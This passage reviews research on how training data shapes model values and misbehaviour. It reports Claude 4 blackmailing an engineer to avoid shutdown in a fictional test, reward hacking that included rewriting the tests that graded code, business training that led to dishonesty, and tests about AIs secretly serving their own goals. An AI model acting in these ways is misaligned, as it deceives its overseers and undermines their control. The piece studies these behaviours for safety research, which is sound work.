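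The calculation with two examples has the same problem. A's influence is −2 and B's is 2, so they cancel out. The training examples' influences on any query add up to zero in any model at the point where its training loss is lowest, because their gradients add up to zero there. Developers usually stop training before that point, so the influences won't cancel exactly, but an investigator should still expect to find some examples that encourage almost any behaviour and others that discourage it.

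A removal test partly answers the objection, because it can show that the top examples made a difference to the behaviour. It doesn't explain why the opposing examples failed to prevent it. The user's message might have resembled the pairs that favoured answering, in which case a developer could correct the behaviour by removing or rewriting a few of them. But changing a few pairs would barely help if the model had instead learned from the whole dataset to refuse less often.

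Sun, Conmy and Engels think predicting the overall effect of a dataset is more informative, since that requires weighing the examples on both sides. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, they report a rank correlation of 0.741 between the predicted and actual changes in Olmo 3's values during DPO. Part of that correlation may reflect the general change in refusals.

### Habits that turn up in the wrong place

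A dataset can be faulty because of what it leaves out, even when every example in it is reasonable. Developers assemble post-training data from many datasets, each meant to teach one thing, such as coding or disagreeing with false claims. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chunky Post-Training* that models also learn accidental features of these datasets and use them as cues for how to respond.

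In one example from Murray and colleagues, a user tells Claude Opus 4.5 that they have accidentally locked their son in his room and his friend is crying. The model treats this as an amusing riddle and replies that the boy is a donkey. Murray and colleagues would say the model can respond with sympathy, but something in the wording triggered a habit it had learned for puzzles. Someone measuring the model's values might instead record a lack of compassion.

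They built a tool called TURF to find the source of such habits. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of each training prompt and ten of each response, and the tool groups similar descriptions of prompts. An investigator can then trace a bad response in four steps:

1. Describe the response and choose the description that best captures what is wrong with it, such as "provides extensive code examples".
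2. Find the 1,000 most similar descriptions among the training responses.
3. Count which kinds of prompt those responses were answering.
4. Compare these with the prompt that caused the problem, and pick the shared feature with the highest count.

The researchers applied this to Tülu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute, which sometimes wrote code when nobody had asked for any. In 831 of the 1,000 matches, the training prompt used formal and elaborate vocabulary. This count means little if formal prompts are common throughout the data, but a search for the word "elucidate" supports a link between formal vocabulary and code. The word appeared about 2,000 times in the training data, and 85 percent of those cases came from a single coding dataset.

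Very small sets of training examples can have the same effect. Only 220 of about 940,000 prompts trained Tülu 3 to identify its maker, yet it sometimes attributed other companies' models to the Allen Institute too.

The case closest to values comes from a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that taught Tülu 3 to challenge users and reject false premises. About 250 of the prompts asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the aeroplane. The model learned to correct the user, but it also wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. A reader of those 250 examples would have found nothing wrong with any of them, since every correction was accurate. The problem was that there were no similar questions with true premises.

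Murray and colleagues tested this explanation by training models on different mixtures of data. False denials became less common when they removed the invention examples, and also when they added examples that answered true questions of the same form. All of these models still correctly rejected more than 90 percent of false claims. Removing the rest of the larger dataset reduced false denials further, so they did not come only from the examples that most resembled them.

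Adding the missing examples seems the better remedy here, because the developers wanted the model to reject false claims. An investigator who looked only for bad examples to delete would probably not think of it. However, the experiments covered only SFT, and the researchers found early signs that reinforcement learning can strengthen or weaken these habits. Their tool also doesn't examine the later training stages, so it could miss a cause in the preference data.

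### What Anthropic traced in Claude

Commercial developers can do this kind of work on their own models but publish much less about it. In 2025 Anthropic found that certain datasets had caused Claude to hallucinate details from fictional scenarios about misaligned AI, and it removed the behaviour with further training. The stories could have this effect even if they were clearly fictional, so an inspector who marked them as harmless because they did not endorse the AI's conduct would have missed the problem.

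In a more recent case, Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 on business skills and on dealing with hostile agents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next model, Opus 4.8, reports that this training inadvertently contributed to misaligned behaviour, including dishonesty. Anthropic therefore left it out of Opus 4.8.

The effects showed up in Vending-Bench 2, a simulation in which a model starts with $500 and runs a vending machine business for a year. Andon Labs, the company that built the test, did not find clear cases of the misconduct seen in earlier models when it reviewed Opus 4.8. But the new model also made much less money:

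| Model | Balance at maximum effort | Balance at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | $10,937 | $7,971 |
| Opus 4.8 | $2,992 | $5,787 |

Anthropic attributes the lower earnings to the model falling for scams more easily and negotiating worse deals. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi suspects that dropping the training also made the model more vulnerable to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material an AI agent reads. This is plausible because the training covered hostile agents, but nobody has tested it separately.

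Comparing the two models is a weaker test than the ones on OLMo 2, because Opus 4.8 differed from its predecessor in other ways. Anthropic also does not describe how it linked the business training to the dishonesty, so outsiders cannot check the claim. Even if Anthropic is right, it has identified a whole training programme but not which part of it taught dishonesty. The same exercises may have taught the model both to recognise a swindler and to behave like one. Anthropic says it is now working on training that improves business skills without the dishonesty.

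## Testing a suspected cause by changing the data and retraining

A controlled experiment changes only one thing, unlike the comparison between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. Researchers train two models with the same design, settings and amount of text, but vary one kind of text, and then test both. If the models differ by more than repeated runs normally would, the change in text caused the difference. Searches, classifiers and influence scores can't establish this because they all use a single version of the training data.

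Removing preference pairs and rerunning DPO follows the same principle, but it tests only for causes in the last stages of training. To test a suspected cause in the pretraining corpus, researchers have to retrain from an earlier point, which involves several choices.

Researchers can test a suspected cause by removing text from the training data or adding more, then retraining. For example, they might suspect that forum threads about failed restaurants make an assistant cautious. Removing the threads tests whether they contributed, but the researchers must replace them with other text so that the second model doesn't get less training. Adding more threads is easier. It can show that such text makes a model cautious, but not that the threads already in the corpus did.

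Researchers can also train from scratch or continue training an existing model. Continuing takes far less compute, but the model then gets the new text last, when its effect may be unusually strong. They can also test the model before or after post-training. People mostly use the post-trained model, and post-training may remove even a large difference.

### Partisan news and forum posts

*From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* (2023) reports an early experiment of this kind. Researchers continued the pretraining of two small language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six partisan collections of news and social media text, which takes less compute than training new models from scratch. They placed the models on a political compass before and after the added training.

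The models generally shifted toward the political leaning of the text they were trained on. Left-leaning Reddit posts caused the biggest change, moving RoBERTa's score on social questions from 2.97 to −3.03, where lower is more liberal. The researchers also split each collection at 20 January 2017, the day Donald Trump took office. Models trained on the later text were further from the political centre.

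This experiment is causal evidence that training text can shift a model's politics. But training on partisan posts is a much stronger treatment than the left-leaning imbalance in Dolma 3, so the experiment doesn't show how much an ordinary corpus does so.

### Pretraining with and without text about AI

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch to test whether the many descriptions of badly behaved AI in a model's corpus, from science fiction to AI safety research, make the model behave worse. This suspected effect, called self-fulfilling misalignment, fits the persona hypothesis, since a model told that it is an AI assistant may draw on whatever its corpus contained about AIs.

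The researchers trained four models that differed in the text about AI in their training data. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data.

To test them, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 questions based on articles, podcasts and a textbook about AI safety. Each question describes a decision facing an AI and offers one aligned and one misaligned option. In one, the AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals.

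For the 2,671 questions based on articles and podcasts, the researchers also generated training documents, such as news articles, research papers and film plots, in which an AI faces a similar choice. Each question had about 2,800 documents in which the AI behaves well and a similar number in which it behaves badly. The 1,503 textbook questions had no matching documents, so they test whether an effect spreads.

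| Training text | Misaligned choices, questions with matching documents | Misaligned choices, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% on misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus about 1% on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out questions. Filtering also helped. The bad examples raised the rate by 6 points on the questions they matched and had no effect on the others.

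A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option 50 percent of the time. The unfiltered model was close to that rate and the model with added bad examples matched it, so neither showed a preference for misconduct.

Some of the unfiltered model's score may also come from a tendency to pick an option by its position. The researchers presented each question in both orders, so a model that always chose the first option would score 50 percent. The unfiltered model had the strongest position bias. If it chose the first option 60 percent of the time, this bias would raise a score of 31 percent to about 35 percent, which would explain part of the gap between the filtered and unfiltered models but not most of it.

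The researchers also trained each version only once, and reused the unfiltered model's pretraining from an earlier project. Their margins of error account for differences in how the questions were worded but not for differences between training runs. If repeated runs typically varied by 5 points, the gap between two single runs would typically vary by about 7, more than the effect of the bad examples. The fall from 45 to 9 percent would still be far too large to be noise.

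### What the test and the filter cover

The multiple-choice test measures which kind of AI a model expects to portray. The right answers are obvious to a capable model. GPT-5.2 chose the misaligned option less than 1 percent of the time as a helpful assistant, and 99 percent of the time when told to choose as a misaligned AI would. The 6.9-billion-parameter models were too weak for realistic tests in which a model uses tools over many steps, so Tice and colleagues can't say whether the good examples would improve behavior in those tests.

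The good examples were also unusually similar to the test questions. No natural corpus would contain 2,800 documents about almost the same dilemma as each test question. The held-out questions reduce this concern, but they cover similar risks in the same format.

Other results suggest the effect is fairly narrow. When the team tried fiction instead, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, it worked much less well. The main models also hardly differed on a test of the Big Five personality traits, such as agreeableness and conscientiousness.

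The filter has the opposite problem, because it removed too much. The researchers wanted it to catch all 230 sample documents that showed AIs or other intelligent beings in conflict with people, while removing less than 10 percent of the corpus, and it flagged 9.3 percent. It removed any document that mentioned "HAL 9000", "OpenAI" or "transformer" even once, presumably including some pages about electrical equipment. It also removed any document that contained both "robot" and "dangerous", however far apart. A news report about a public meeting on military ethics at Carnegie Mellon University was among the documents removed.

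Something in that 9.3 percent probably raised the rate of misaligned choices, but the experiment can't show that stories about evil machines were responsible. The filter also removed neutral and favourable writing about AI, and random repeats of other documents replaced everything it removed. A better test would remove only the negative portrayals from one model's data and an equal amount of neutral writing about AI from another's.

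### Adding the text early or late

All four models then went through the same SFT and DPO, based on the Dolci data for Olmo 3. The team also trained versions that got the extra documents only in midtraining, or only in a final billion tokens, half of which were new documents. The table gives the rates of misaligned choices on the held-out questions. For the second column, the researchers told each model it was a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

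| Documents added | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.6% | 31.3% |
| Misaligned AI, throughout | 40.1% | 14.5% |
| Misaligned AI, midtraining only | 59.8% | 38.0% |
| Misaligned AI, at the very end | 67.9% | 38.1% |
| Well-behaved AI, throughout | 5.9% | 7.1% |
| Well-behaved AI, midtraining only | 4.3% | 13.3% |
| Well-behaved AI, at the very end | 0.6% | 8.7% |

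Adding the bad examples late in training raised misalignment well above chance, and some of the effect survived post-training. This is better evidence for self-fulfilling misalignment than the main comparison, and it used less than a tenth as much added text. It also means that testing suspect text by adding it only at the end of training, which takes less compute, could greatly overstate the effect of the same text scattered through a corpus.

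The strangest result is that the model trained with examples of misaligned AI throughout behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. Someone who ranked the four original training sets by how often they depicted misaligned AI would have expected this model's assistant to behave worst, but it behaved second best.

Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. They cite earlier work with a similar finding but did not test this explanation. The model's misaligned choices had also dropped sharply in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the share of bad examples stayed the same, and the researchers could not explain why. Because they did only one run, the drop could be a quirk of that model.

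The benefit of the good examples lasted through further training on ordinary coding and multiple-choice data, but it did not protect the models from emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned when the researchers fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice. Kyle O'Brien, one of the researchers, has since written that follow-up work on this problem has had "modestly positive results" but is not ready for production use.

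Better post-training may achieve as much as the added documents. Tice and colleagues also tested OLMo 2 7B, which had ordinary pretraining data. Given the same instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, it chose the misaligned option on 3.7 percent of held-out questions, compared with 7.1 percent for the model with good examples throughout. This suggests that a developer can get a low score without special pretraining text, although the comparison isn't controlled because OLMo 2 differs in other ways.

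### Documents about reward hacking

The experiment by Tice and colleagues used documents that show AIs making choices. In 2025, Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic had tested whether documents that only describe a behaviour could change how a model behaves. They studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*.

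Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote two sets of documents. One set describes a world where Claude often hacks rewards, and the other describes a world where it never does. Neither set contains demonstrations of reward hacking. The two sets use words related to reward hacking about equally often, so the effect of merely mentioning the subject should cancel out, and any difference between models trained on them should come mainly from what the documents claim about Claude.

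| Model | Reward hacking before | After documents saying Claude hacks | After documents saying it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model in an internal series | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Claude Haiku base model | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The documents that describe hacking did not increase it in one of the smaller models, and the researchers don't know why. They call the whole study preliminary.

In the largest model, the documents against reward hacking also raised the share of answers whose reasoning mentioned pursuing reward from 0.5 to 2.2 percent. Hu and colleagues think this happened because some of the documents say that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward. A person labelling the documents for their attitude to reward hacking would have marked these as a good influence and could easily have missed the effect.

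Realistic post-training removed nearly all of the worst behaviour, such as rewriting the tests that graded the model's code, but weaker effects on subtler behaviour remained. An effect can also be dormant until later training. The researchers took models that showed very little reward seeking after SFT, when an audit would have found little difference between them, and trained them in a simple environment that rewarded hacking. All of them began to hack more, and those that had earlier trained on the documents describing hacking became much more focused on reward.

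Training documents can also change what a model learns from its own misconduct. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a later Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which a model that learned to hack rewards also became misaligned in other ways. Training on documents that broke the association between reward hacking and bad behaviour eliminated the wider misalignment.

### Stories for Claude

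Critics of the self-fulfilling account accept that pretraining has some influence but doubt that it matters much in a finished assistant. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls it "a minority influence". The group points out that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be rather than like the Terminator.

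In a fictional test, Claude 4 sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic concluded in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that this happened because the safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat. When the model acted on its own with tools, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in a sabotage test when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude.

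They then continued training a base model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the character it wants Claude to have) and on stories about admirable AIs. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In experiments with a smaller Claude model, the benefit of the constitution documents lasted through reinforcement learning.

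This result, from a far more capable model, supports the finding that good examples in pretraining-style text can improve behaviour. It is weaker evidence about the original cause. Kutasov and colleagues say the model "most likely" learned to expect such behaviour from science fiction, but they did not remove the science fiction and retrain. Their first test of the stories also used a comparison model trained on no extra documents, so it doesn't separate the effect of the stories' content from the effect of more training on prose.

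It is unclear why stories helped Claude but did so little for the smaller models that Tice and colleagues trained. Claude's base model may be better at generalising from fiction. Many of the stories Claude was trained on also narrated the AI's reasons and inner state. Kutasov and colleagues suspect this is important, though they say any stories about kind and ethical AIs might be enough.

In another comparison, they fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an assistant faces temptations much like those in the tests and never gives in. The average misalignment rate fell only from 22 to 15 percent. They then generated new responses with instructions that encouraged the assistant to reason about its values, deleted those instructions, and again kept only the transcripts where it behaved well. Training on this version lowered the rate to about 3 percent. An inspector who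 labelled each transcript by what the assistant did would have given both datasets the same label.

In a third dataset, users ask for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and the assistant gives careful answers, but faces no temptations itself. Training on three million tokens of this advice worked as well on the tests as training on 85 million tokens of the improved transcripts, and led to better results on a broader assessment of the model's conduct.

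That broader assessment matters because training on material close to a test can improve the score without fixing the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on scenarios like the blackmail test and almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The 9 percent that Tice and colleagues achieved could also overstate the improvement, since they used documents matched to their questions.

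### What a run costs and who can afford one

Tice and colleagues estimate that one complete run takes about 20,000 hours of Nvidia H100 processor time. At their assumed price of $1.75 per hour, a run costs $35,000. Rental prices vary, and each extra dollar per hour adds $20,000. The table uses their price and an illustrative $3 per hour.

| Experiment | Chip-hours | At $1.75 | At $3 |
|---|---|---|---|
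| One run with 6.9 billion parameters | 20,000 | $35,000 | $60,000 |
| Four versions, one run each | 80,000 | $140,000 | $240,000 |
| Four versions, three runs each | 240,000 | $420,000 | $720,000 |
| Only a final billion tokens of training | About 36 | About $65 | About $110 |
| One run with 32 billion parameters on 5.93 trillion tokens | About 1 million | $1.75 million | $3 million |

The last two rows are rough estimates that assume cost is proportional to both the number of parameters and the number of tokens. The row for a final billion tokens also leaves out post-training.

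A well-funded university group could therefore run a small experiment from scratch, and almost any research group could afford the late additions. Repeating each run to measure the noise is harder to afford, which is why Tice and colleagues did not do it. Only a large organisation could realistically repeat the pretraining of a model like Olmo 3 32B for each suspected cause. For a commercial model, only the developer has the corpus needed for such a test.

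Most people who want to test a cause will therefore have to use a small model and hope the result holds in larger ones. Some evidence suggests it can, since good examples improved behaviour in both the 6.9-billion-parameter models and Claude. In the reward-hacking study, documents describing hacking increased reward-seeking reasoning more in larger models, so a small model might understate some effects. But the increase in hacking itself tracked model size less consistently, and Kutasov and colleagues say they lack systematic evidence about how their methods scale.

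Results from small models probably predict the direction of an effect better than its size. Commercial assistants also go through much more post-training, including reinforcement learning, which Tice and colleagues left out.

Researchers also don't know whether an effect depends on the documents' share of the corpus or on how many there are. Tice and colleagues paid about $500 per billion tokens for some of their synthetic text. If good examples must make up 1 percent of the corpus, K2-Horizon's 22 trillion tokens would require 220 billion tokens of them, which would cost $110,000 at that rate. If the 5.5 billion tokens used in the small model are enough at any size, the cost would be $2,750.

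The answer matters just as much for harmful text. A suspect batch that changes a small model could be harmless in a corpus forty times larger if the effect depends on the batch's share of the corpus, but just as harmful there if it depends on the number of documents. Research on planted documents suggests that the number matters more, at least for text designed to have an effect. Tice and colleagues list the question as open for text about how AIs behave.
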